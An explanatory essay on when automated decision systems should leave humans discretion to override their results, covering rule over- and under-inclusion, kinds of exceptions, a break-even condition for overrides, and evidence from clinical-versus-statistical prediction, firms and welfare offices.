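# When automated decision systems should preserve human discretion for exceptions

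## Rules, exceptions and discretion

An automated decision system is software that decides cases about people, or recommends decisions, by applying written rules, a statistical formula or an AI model to recorded facts. Governments use such systems to set benefits, assess care needs and advise judges on bail. Companies use them to screen job applicants and handle refunds. A rule that works well across thousands of cases gives a plainly wrong answer in some of them, a problem much older than computers. One response is to leave officials some discretion, meaning authority to choose among outcomes in a case instead of applying a fixed rule. Officials can then correct the rule's wrong answers, but they can also make mistakes in cases the rule would have got right, or unfairly favour some people.

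In a hypothetical example, a benefits office pays a rent supplement of $400 a month to any household whose payroll records show income below $1,500 for the previous month. Software reads the records and issues the decision. The supplement is meant to keep people who cannot afford their rent from losing their homes.

### Why every general rule has exceptions

The income line is only a rough proxy for that purpose. A student on a low wage whose wealthy parents cover the rent gets the supplement without needing it, while a cleaner who earned $1,600 and lost the job on the last day of the month gets nothing. *Rules and the Rule of Law*, by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), calls these failures over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and holds that every general rule is liable to them. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, admits some reckless drivers and excludes some careful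 ones. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when it is written can fail later in circumstances nobody imagined.

Aristotle saw the same thing in the fourth century BC. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that laws have to be written in general terms, but human affairs vary too much for such terms to fit every case, so lawmakers settle for what holds for the most part. He blamed neither the law nor the lawmaker for the resulting errors. His remedy was equity, which means deciding the case as the lawmaker would have if he had been present and known the facts. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. His test works well for the cleaner, since a legislature that wanted to prevent evictions would surely have taken a lost job into account. It helps less where the legislators disagreed among themselves, or wanted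 strict rules to keep costs down.

Schauer argues that officials treat something as a rule only if they follow it even where it misses its purpose. If caseworkers pay everyone who, on reflection, cannot afford the rent, the $1,500 line is only a rule of thumb. A power to make exceptions is therefore a power to revise the rule, and the issue is who should have it. Schauer imagines a police officer who concludes, perhaps correctly, that an unauthorised wiretap would stop a dangerous criminal. Schauer would still be reluctant to give officers that choice, because they would also use it when they were mistaken. His book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) accordingly treats rules as ways of dividing power among decision-makers. He also describes a middle position, which he thinks fits much of American law, in which officials follow the rule unless a quick look, rather than a full review of the case,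 reveals a very strong reason not to.

Rules that software learns from past cases have the same weakness. Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that training usually optimises average performance, which does not guarantee good performance for any particular person. The training data may contain few people like the applicant, conditions may have changed since, or the record may lack the decisive fact. Adding inputs helps only up to a point, because the more detail an office uses to describe an applicant, the fewer past applicants resemble that person, and some of what will determine the outcome has not happened yet. The office also cannot list the exceptions in advance; if it could, it would correct the rule to account for them.

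### Four grounds for departing from a result

People who ask for an exception may be asking for different things, and an office that treats all their requests alike will choose the wrong remedy for some of them.

The cleaner's case is a missing-fact exception. The payroll record is accurate, but the rule gets the case wrong because the decisive fact, the lost job, is not among its inputs. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but that person has broken a leg. Facts available to the human decision-maker but not to the algorithm are called private information. The remedy is to provide a way to get the fact to somebody who can act on it and, if the same fact keeps coming up, to add a question about it to the form.

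A hardship exception applies when the office has applied the rule correctly to the right facts, but the result defeats the rule's purpose or is disproportionately harsh. For example, a household that earned $1,505 because of one extra shift might lose its whole $400 supplement and face eviction. More information would not change the result, so somebody needs authority to depart from the rule. Where the hardship recurs, a better rule may do more good than repeated exceptions. For instance, the supplement could shrink gradually as income rises.

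Mercy means treating someone more leniently than they deserve under a correctly applied rule. For example, an office might waive a just penalty for a claimant who hid earnings for a year and is now dying. John Tasioulas's *Mercy* (2003) distinguishes mercy, which is motivated by charitable concern for the wrongdoer, from equity, which removes a punishment the person never truly deserved. Legal labels don't always follow this distinction. Adam Perry's draft paper, also titled *Mercy*, discusses Sharanda Jones, who received life without parole for a first, non-violent drug offence. President Obama cut her sentence to sixteen years in 2015. Legally, this was clemency, but Obama's stated reason was that the punishment did not fit the crime, which makes it a hardship exception.

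Correcting data or redrafting rules cannot provide mercy, so an institution that wants mercy has to give someone the power to grant it. That power fits awkwardly into modern administration. In *The Ascent of the Administrative State and the Demise of Mercy*, Barkow (2008) observes that clemency and jury nullification (a jury's refusal to convict despite the law) give untrained people unreviewable authority, though she would keep a place for that power in criminal justice.

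A system error is a wrong result caused by bad data, faulty code or a misapplied rule. For example, if the payroll feed counts a payslip twice, a household that earned $1,200 appears to have earned $2,400. The household met the rule all along, so it needs a correction, not discretion. The office also needs to find everyone else affected by the same fault. A well-meaning caseworker who fixes such files one at a time without reporting them may keep the fault hidden.

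Some of these grounds appear in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas. For each of 21 magistrates, the researchers generated every small decision tree (a short chain of yes-or-no questions) that predicted the magistrate's rulings about as well as the best such tree. About 18% of the rulings matched none of the trees. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these and traced every one to a form error, to charges elsewhere that the county's data lacked, or to another detail that was available to the magistrate but missing from the data. One defendant, for example, said he had missed court because he was in custody in another jurisdiction, which an algorithm working from the county's data would have missed. The study explains why the rulings were hard to predict but does not establish that they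 were right. Its explanations also come from the magistrates' own notes, which would be unlikely to include an admission of prejudice.

### What the person is allowed to do

"A human in the loop" can describe several jobs. In the benefits office, a caseworker might decide each claim with the software's recommendation on the screen, and nothing happens until the caseworker chooses. Or the software's result might take effect by default unless the caseworker steps in with an override, a decision to replace the result that a rule, score or AI system gave in a particular case. An appeals officer sees only the claims whose owners complain. And a policy director may never open a file, but can move the $1,500 line for everybody. (Under some designs the software itself chooses which cases to hand over, which is known as deferral.)

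The first two jobs raise a problem that comparing people with machines does not settle. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish an algorithm's accuracy relative to a judge's from the effect of giving the judge its advice. A tool can predict better than judges and still change nothing if they ignore it. In their framework, the algorithm uses only recorded facts, while the judge is also influenced by private information, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, and by noise, such as fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. Private information and noise are harder to tell apart in a courtroom than on paper, because a judge who sees contrition in a defendant's face may have learned something or may only be reacting to demeanour.

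Advice from an automated system also affects the judgment of the person who receives it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that people with this bias miss errors even when they have the information that would expose them. The paper also describes algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount its forecasts even though it still outperforms the human alternative. A caseworker with either tendency will misuse the power to override, by failing to make exceptions or by overruling sound results.

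### When a power of override pays

Whether the power to override is worth having depends on how often officials use it rightly and wrongly, and how much each matters. Suppose a share r of cases are true exceptions, which should be decided differently from what the rule dictates. The official correctly overrides the rule in a fraction h of these and wrongly overrides it in a fraction f of the rest. Compared with leaving the rule's result in place, a right override brings an average gain G and a wrong one brings an average loss L.

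Out of N cases, N·r are exceptions, and the official puts N·r·h of them right, for a total gain of N·r·h·G. The other N·(1 − r) cases were fine as they stood. The official spoils N·(1 − r)·f of those, at a total cost of N·(1 − r)·f·L. Dividing both totals by N gives the break-even condition. Overrides help when

r·h·G > (1 − r)·f·L

If r = 5%, h = 80% and f = 10%, then 1,000 claims include 50 exceptions, of which the official catches 40, and 950 ordinary claims, of which the official wrongly overrides 95. The official is rather good at the job but still makes more than twice as many wrong overrides as right ones, because there are nineteen ordinary claims for every exception. The power to override therefore produces a net gain only if 40·G exceeds 95·L, which means a right override must gain more than 2.375 times what a wrong one loses.

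Schauer gives the same reasoning in words. He would multiply the frequency of each type of error by its harm, and he asks whether it can be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. If only the number of mistakes mattered, the benefits office should forbid overrides, since the rule alone makes 50 mistakes per thousand and the official makes 105 (10 missed exceptions and 95 new errors). Differences in harm can reverse that conclusion. If a right override prevents an eviction and a wrong one pays $400 to somebody who could have managed without it, G may be many times L. If caseworkers can also use overrides to take the supplement away, a wrong one may cause an eviction, and the case for allowing overrides becomes much weaker.

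The official's ability to recognize exceptions matters as much as the stakes. An official who cannot tell exceptions from ordinary claims overrides both at the same rate, so h equals f, and with r at 5% the gain must exceed nineteen times the loss for discretion to be worthwhile. If the gain were that large, the office would do even better by reversing every result, so it should change the rule. Private information is one of the main things that can raise h above f.

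Suppose instead that only an appeals officer can override decisions, with the same h and f as before, and that half of the true exceptions appeal but only 5% of the others do. Of the original 1,000 claims, the officer now makes 20 right overrides and about five wrong ones, so the break-even ratio falls from 2.375 to about 0.24. However, the 25 exceptions who don't appeal go uncorrected. With these invented numbers, letting caseworkers override any claim is better than relying on appeals only when G is more than about 4.5 times L.

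Overrides may also be limited. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models street-level bureaucrats, public employees such as caseworkers and police officers who deal with people directly and decide their cases. In its example, a caseworker can move only a few homeless households from emergency shelter into transitional housing. The caseworker should override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later. With two days and one override left, today's gain must exceed the average gain that tomorrow offers, counting the chance that it offers none. The model assumes that caseworkers judge the gain correctly, so it does not cover mistaken overrides.

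The values in the condition are hard to estimate for a real office. Managers can easily count overrides, which in the example come to 13.5% of claims. But an office where 15% of claims are exceptions, and where caseworkers catch 80% of them and wrongly override under 2% of the rest, would have the same override rate and do far better. Missed exceptions go unnoticed unless someone complains. Many wrong decisions are also impossible to identify later. Cen and Raghavan note, for example, that a defendant refused bail cannot prove that he would have come to court. For hardship and mercy, G and L are partly moral judgements that no later event will confirm. Even in criminal justice, where the research is unusually well developed, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found high override rates and little evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

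### Consistency and being heard

The break-even condition also leaves out how outcomes compare between people. After setting aside the rulings that no tree could explain, Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases. The same magistrate ruled the same way on matched cases about 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Two claimants with the same file could fairly resent that, however accurate the decisions are on average. The philosopher Ross Harrison similarly objects that mercy by the state treats like cases differently without justification. Tasioulas replies that mercy can rest on grounds that recur, such as sincere repentance, and so need not depend on whim. His reply holds only to the extent that officials are willing to apply the same grounds to everyone.

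The opposing claim is that people are owed attention to their own case. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can provide this "individual justice", which he distinguishes from consistency and non-discrimination, and he warns that institutions may provide it unevenly. An appeals system, for example, favours claimants who know how to write an appeal. Cen and Raghavan base a similar claim on dignity. They argue that a decision-maker should inflict harm only after taking due care to rule out the possibility that the person is an exception, and that greater harm requires more care. Their most extreme example is *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender's character and record. A decision about a $400 supplement requires much less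 care than that, but if a tenant is about to lose a home, it probably requires more than a quick check of last month's payroll.

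## Statistical formulas against expert judgement

The power to override a rule is most useful when the person who holds it can tell which cases the rule gets wrong. The largest body of evidence on that skill comes from psychology. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared predictions made by experts and by simple formulas, using facts about the same people, and checked them against what happened. Paul Meehl, who devised the broken-leg example, collected about twenty of these studies in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

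### What the comparisons test

Meehl asked how best to combine a set of facts about a person to predict which of a few outcomes will occur, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. This is a narrower question than whether machines should replace professionals. In what psychologists call the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over. In the mechanical method, they apply a procedure that always gives the same answer to the same facts, such as an equation or a table of past rates. Grove and Meehl (1996) stress in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the distinction does not depend on the kind of facts. A nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn can go into an equation, and a psychologist can weigh test scores by intuition.

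In the earliest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois parolees one point for each favourable factor on a list of 21, such as the type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares the tally with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men each psychiatrist expected to break parole, 30% and 51% did, compared with 51% for Burgess's tally. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for every man.

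In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used two numbers, an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Their predictions were about as good as the equation's for women and worse for men.

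The counsellors had information that the formula lacked, and it did not help them. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the expert had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula use more information than the expert had. A lack of information therefore cannot explain the cases where experts did worse.

### How large the advantage is

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 comparisons in total. They counted a study for one side only if its median difference was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas won in 64 studies, experts won in 8, and the other 64 were roughly tied. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common, though the researchers had hoped to find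 fields where experts excel. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference.

Grove's team excluded studies in which the experts could decline to predict difficult cases while the formula had to predict every case. That makes sense if the aim is a fair comparison. But an official who can override a rule is in a similar position to those experts, able to step in where confident and leave the rest to the rule. An office considering overrides needs to know how well experts decide the cases they pick, whereas the 136 studies measure how well they decide all cases.

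Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners and found 67 usable studies. In their most stringent set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. According to Recht, the formula did better in 52% of those comparisons, the clinician did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in 38%.

The largest gap between formulas and experts comes from hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found that combining applicants' data by formula rather than by expert judgement improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well. The percentage refers to validity, the correlation between predicted and actual performance, where 0 means no relation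 and 1 a perfect one. A rise from 0.3 to 0.45 would count as a 50% improvement, but would not mean half as many bad hires.

Formulas seem to have less of an advantage over experts in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies, across 13 conditions, that tested doctors and diagnostic rules on the same patients. It reported missed diagnoses separately from false alarms, in which a healthy patient is suspected of having the disease. An overall accuracy figure would combine the two. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed about the same proportion of diagnoses, and in 9 of those 36 the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more diagnoses in 8 comparisons. It missed fewer in only 2, and raised more false alarms in both, so no rule beat the doctors on both measures.

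Sanders and her co-authors think most of the differences reflect where each side set its threshold for suspecting disease, so the better method depends on how much worse a missed diagnosis is than an unnecessary test. The doctors had also often examined the patient. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, noticed the same about the few medical studies in which experts did better. In one, a critical care specialist who had taken the patient's history and done a physical examination predicted more accurately than a scoring system called APACHE-II. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival in intensive care better than such judgements did. All these studies compared doctors with rules. Randomised trials of care with and without a rule would be more useful to a hospital, but Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of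 the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic …*, judged most of the 27 they found to be at high or uncertain risk of bias.

Comparisons in parole and admissions have another weakness because outcomes are known only for the people whom the experts let through. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, interviewers rated prisoners before the parole board decided, and the board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Over the next year, the ratings correlated with parolees' failures at no more than 0.06, while three facts from the file, including the number of convictions, gave a correlation of 0.22. But the interviewers may have been good at identifying men likely to fail, who stayed in prison and whose behaviour on parole nobody could observe. Dawes and colleagues concede this possibility. They reply that critics need a new excuse of this kind for every field, while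 one simple explanation, that formulas predict better, covers them all. This reply is fair for the literature as a whole, but the Pennsylvania figures still leave out the men who stayed in prison.

### Why even crude formulas do well

The simple explanation is that people are good at deciding which facts matter and bad at combining them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) illustrates this with a study of 193 patients who had died of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable. Expert doctors rated features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients had lived, but the ratings of separate features did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them.

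Part of the trouble is inconsistency. An expert who gives the same file a different weight after lunch adds noise to the prediction. Researchers separate this from ignorance with the lens model equation, which breaks down r, the correlation between an expert's predictions and the outcomes:

r = G·Rs·Re + C·√(1 − Rs²)·√(1 − Re²)

Re is how well the best linear formula (a weighted sum of the recorded facts) predicts the outcome. Rs is how closely the expert's own predictions follow some linear formula, which measures consistency. G is how well the expert's formula agrees with the best one. C measures whether the expert's departures from that formula correlate with the best formula's errors. An expert who spots real exceptions should have a positive C.

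A linear formula fitted to an expert's past predictions can outperform the expert because it applies his policy every time. The formula's correlation with the outcome is G·Re, where Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear formula for predicting it, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. The expert's correlation with the outcome also depends on Rs, the correlation between his predictions and the formula fitted to them, and on C, the correlation between the parts of his predictions and of the outcome that the formulas don't explain. If Re is 0.5, G is 0.9, Rs is 0.8 and C is zero, the expert achieves 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 and the formula fitted to his predictions achieves 0.45. The expert can match that formula only if C reaches about 0.17.

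Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, tested this substitution across 52 prediction tasks. The models beat the people they imitated in 42 of them, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices, 0.03 for experts and zero in medicine. After correction for measurement error, in a somewhat smaller set of tasks, the average gain rose to 0.23 and medicine had the largest gain, at 0.35. Because the medical result changes so much with the method of analysis, it is weak support for any claim about doctors in particular.

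Dawes and colleagues report that the part of expert judgement that a linear model does not capture is consistently unrelated to accuracy. This counts against experts who believe they see subtle patterns in a file. The finding applies less to officials who learn something outside the file, such as from a phone call or visit, because many of these studies gave the experts only a paper profile.

Even a badly weighted formula can beat an expert. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 formulas for each of several prediction tasks by choosing the weights at random, fixing only the direction in which each fact should count. They also tried putting the facts on a common scale and giving each the same weight. The table shows the correlations with the true outcome. The last column is for weights fitted statistically to one group of people and then applied to another.

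| Prediction | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

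Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank people similarly. If X and Y are two unrelated facts on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.8. When the facts tend to go together, as grades and test scores do, the correlation is even higher. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that they beat equal weights on new people only when there are fifteen or twenty past cases for every fact. This fits the table, where the psychiatric study had 861 patients and the student studies had about a hundred people each. Both methods still depend on experts to choose the relevant facts and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

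Even the best formulas correlate only weakly with outcomes. Dawes's admissions formula correlated at about 0.4 with later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee. A university dean dismissed the improvement, saying that twice nothing is nothing. Dawes answered that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the rest. Much of what happens to a student or a parolee depends on luck and on events after the decision, so even an alert official could not have caught many of a formula's errors.

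### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best objection to relying on formulas with his example of the broken leg. In Grove and Meehl's fuller version, an equation gives a man a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that he is in a hip cast. It would be foolish to keep the 0.84 estimate. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have thought of including them. Grove and Meehl argue that such facts still matter because, although each may be rare, there are many of them, and together they may affect a sizeable group of people.

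Grove and Meehl's main argument against letting experts overrule a formula is arithmetical. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where the expert departs from the formula. If those departures were right more often than wrong, the expert would be more accurate overall. Experts are not, so their departures cannot be right more often than wrong. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts believe otherwise because they remember the mistakes they prevented and forget the ones they introduced.

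The argument is valid, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. In 64 of the 136 studies, experts and formulas were roughly equally accurate, so experts who departed from the formula were right about half the time. The argument also counts every mistake as equally bad, unlike the break-even condition for overrides.

Grove and Meehl concede that an expert's bad disagreements with a formula can outweigh his good ones. He may disagree because he knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg, or because he weighs the same facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose an expert and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 200. In 20 of these the expert knows of something like a broken leg, and he is right in 18. In the other 180 he weighs the same facts differently, and he is right in 80. In total he is right 98 times and the formula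 102 times, so he looks slightly worse. Yet an office that let him override the formula only in the 20 special cases would make 16 more correct predictions than the formula alone. If the office instead persuaded him to ignore broken legs and left his other habits alone, his record would get worse.

Grove and Meehl therefore advise experts to overrule the formula only when the reason is very clear. In the original broken-leg example, they explain, anyone can verify the hip cast, and everyone agrees about how it affects a person's movements. An impression such as "He seemed motivated at interview" meets neither condition. A bail defendant's proof that he missed court because he was in custody elsewhere comes close to meeting both, but a magistrate's sense that he looked evasive does not. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether overrides on such clear grounds improve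 predictions.

Researchers had some evidence on what happens when experts see the formula's answer and may change it. Dawes and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians who knew a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis made less valid judgements than the rule alone. In another experiment, people had to pick which of two players had won a baseball award, knowing that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers had tried this in only a few settings.

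Dawes also ran an informal test on his own department. The psychology faculty at the University of Oregon had agreed to stop reading applications below a cut-off based on grades and test scores. Dawes secretly passed on some from below the line when he saw a strength that the numbers did not reflect. His colleagues never noticed, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of a place. For every applicant below the line with an unusual strength, there was another above it with a comparable one. When places are limited, an exception for one person takes a place from someone else, who may also have a hidden merit. A benefits office that pays everyone who qualifies does not face this problem in the same form.

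### Adding the expert's observations to the formula

If experts notice useful things but combine them badly, an office can ask them to record what they notice and let the formula combine it, as Dawes and colleagues propose. Anything clinicians believe the model leaves out, even how much they liked the person they interviewed, can become another input, and later outcomes will show whether it predicts anything.

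In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient's character, and Wittman set the weights by judgement. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. For patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The psychiatrists also decided how each patient had done, at a meeting after the treatment, which should have helped their predictions if it had any effect.

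In the benefits office, this would mean adding a question about lost jobs to the form and recording what happened to the people who answered yes. The method does not suit facts that turn up once in ten thousand files, because the office will never have enough cases to estimate their effect. The office also cannot cover every combination of facts, since ten yes-or-no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups, as Grove and Meehl point out. Meehl's own example, the broken leg, is one of the rare facts that the proposal cannot handle, so someone still has to be able to act on it.

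Formulas also need upkeep. Dawes and colleagues argue that formulas adapt to change better than experts do, because an office can re-estimate the weights as outcomes come in, while few clinicians check what became of their clients. Recht points out that institutions often neglect this work. Technology companies retrain their prediction systems constantly, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they lose accuracy within years. Staff can correct an outdated score only if they see enough outcomes to notice that it has become less accurate.

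### What average accuracy leaves out

Recht argues that Meehl's result was close to inevitable, because once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success, the best predictor is almost by definition a statistical rule.

The proof groups together people whose records are identical. Let q be the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the scores for predicting p when it does and does not occur. Anyone who gives the whole group the same prediction earns an average score of

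q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)

The only fact about the people in this expression is q, the frequency of the outcome among people with the same record, so the best prediction depends only on q. If 70 out of 100 borrowers with the same record repay their loans, the best yes-or-no prediction is that each will repay, which is right 70 times. Nobody who works from the record alone can do better. An office has to estimate q from past cases, so the formula's advantage also depends on the future resembling the past.

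Recht's proof assumes that people with the same record get the same prediction, but an expert with private information can make different predictions for them. Suppose a loan officer learns that 5 of the 100 borrowers have just lost their jobs, predicts that these 5 will default, and is right about 4. She now gets 73 predictions right, three more than the best formula that uses only the record. The proof therefore explains why experts lose when they work from the same file as the formula, but it does not cover broken-leg cases, in which the expert knows a relevant fact that is not in the file.

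The experiments are relevant to private information, since the experts often had more of it than the formulas did and still failed to beat them. But the experiments would have missed an improvement as small as the loan officer's. Grove's team treated gaps of less than about ten percentage points as ties, so they would have recorded no advantage for a professional who followed the formula in 95 cases out of 100 and made excellent use of the other five. Poor average accuracy is good evidence against letting experts decide every case their own way, but much weaker evidence against giving them a narrow power to override the formula.

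Meehl's reply to experts who insist that a case is different was to record how often they are right when they say so, and to ignore them if the table is right more often. An office can do this for missing-fact exceptions by logging each override with its reason and following up the outcome. It would soon learn from the loan officer's five predictions whether she predicts well.

Recht opposes letting statistical formulas make the final decision because the person affected cares about what happens to him, not about an average. This is not a valid objection to using statistics for prediction. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six and a revolver with five. He should choose the first, even though he has no use for long-run averages. Recht's stronger argument is that doctors and trial judges often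 weigh benefits that the scoring leaves out. A hit rate would not show that anything had gone wrong for the household that loses its rent supplement over a $5 excess, because no prediction failed. Seventy years of comparisons between formulas and experts provide almost no evidence about hardship exceptions and mercy.

### When firms let staff overrule the software

Evidence from companies is more direct, because their employees saw a recommendation and could depart from it when they chose to.

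*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after firms adopted the test stayed about 15% longer, which matters in jobs that people leave quickly. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who made more exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions mainly because they noticed something the test could not measure, those who made more of them should have hired workers at least as good.

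The result suggests that many of these overrides came from bias or misjudgement, and that the firms would have gained by restricting them. It concerns managers' overall habits, so some exceptions may have been right, and a manager who made very few may have made good ones. Managers may also care about more than how long a hire stays. Still, the study is much more relevant to an office than Meehl's comparisons, because the managers had met the applicants and chose when to disagree with the test.

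*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that when merchants at a seller of replacement car parts overrode its software, they lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. Their overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage of their life cycle but lowered it for mature and declining products. A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history for the software to learn from, while a merchant may know which car models will soon need it. For an old part, the records already contain most of what the merchant knows. Such a firm could allow overrides for new products and forbid them for old ones, which is easier to enforce than asking merchants to be careful.

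Warehouse workers overrule software for reasons that have little to do with prediction. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines packing at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing overall. The researchers distinguish two causes. Sometimes workers found a better solution using information the algorithm lacked, such as that a soft item folds up smaller than its listed size. At other times they found the prescribed arrangement too fiddly and used a bigger box.

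The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to prescribe more room for those packages from the start. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. As in Dawes's proposal, the staff's behaviour became an input to the formula, but the new algorithm predicted the workers' choice of box whether or not it was the better one. That is harmless when the only result is some extra cardboard. A benefits system trained to predict its caseworkers' overrides in this way would also reproduce their prejudices.

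## Mercy and bias in welfare offices and criminal sentencing

Firms can score their employees' overrides by profit, packing time or how long a new hire stays. Welfare offices and courts seldom have such a measure, because their staff also decide who deserves help or leniency, and people may still disagree about those decisions years later. Research on public officials has therefore looked mostly at who benefits from their discretion and whether they treat similar people alike.

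### Too many clients and too little time

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argues that the daily decisions of teachers, police officers and caseworkers add up to the policy that citizens actually experience. Lawmakers rarely manage to remove this discretion, because much of the work is too varied for written instructions and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Adding rules does not reliably limit discretion either. The welfare regulations of Lipsky's day were so long, and changed so often, that staff could follow only the most basic ones. Software may constrain staff more than rulebooks did. De Boer and Raaphorst found in *Automation and discretion* (2021) that Dutch inspectors who worked with automated systems felt they had less discretion.

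Officials also use a rule's existing exceptions to get round it. The US Veterans Administration once barred its hospitals from treating outpatients, except for tests and similar care before an expected admission. Lipsky infers that doctors put many patients on the pre-admission list without expecting to admit them. When the agency began to allow outpatient care, one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight to the new programme. In 1968, the Boston housing authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects by race, under which staff could offer applicants homes only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to keep the better projects for elderly white tenants told these applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Because files often went missing, staff could also favour an applicant by finding that person's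 file. A manager who saw only the paperwork would have had trouble distinguishing the doctors' evasion of a bad rule from the housing staff's evasion of a good one.

Lack of time affects how officials use their discretion. Lipsky observes that a caseworker could respond flexibly to any one client but not to all of them, so offices make people wait, discourage questions and sort cases into standard types. He describes a study by Carl Hosticka of legal aid lawyers, who filled in a form as they interviewed clients. In an average 35-minute interview, the lawyers interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted them 3.8 times. A client with an unusual problem had little chance to explain it, so the lawyers went on believing that most cases were alike. An official who meets the client can in theory learn private information, but may never hear it if hurried.

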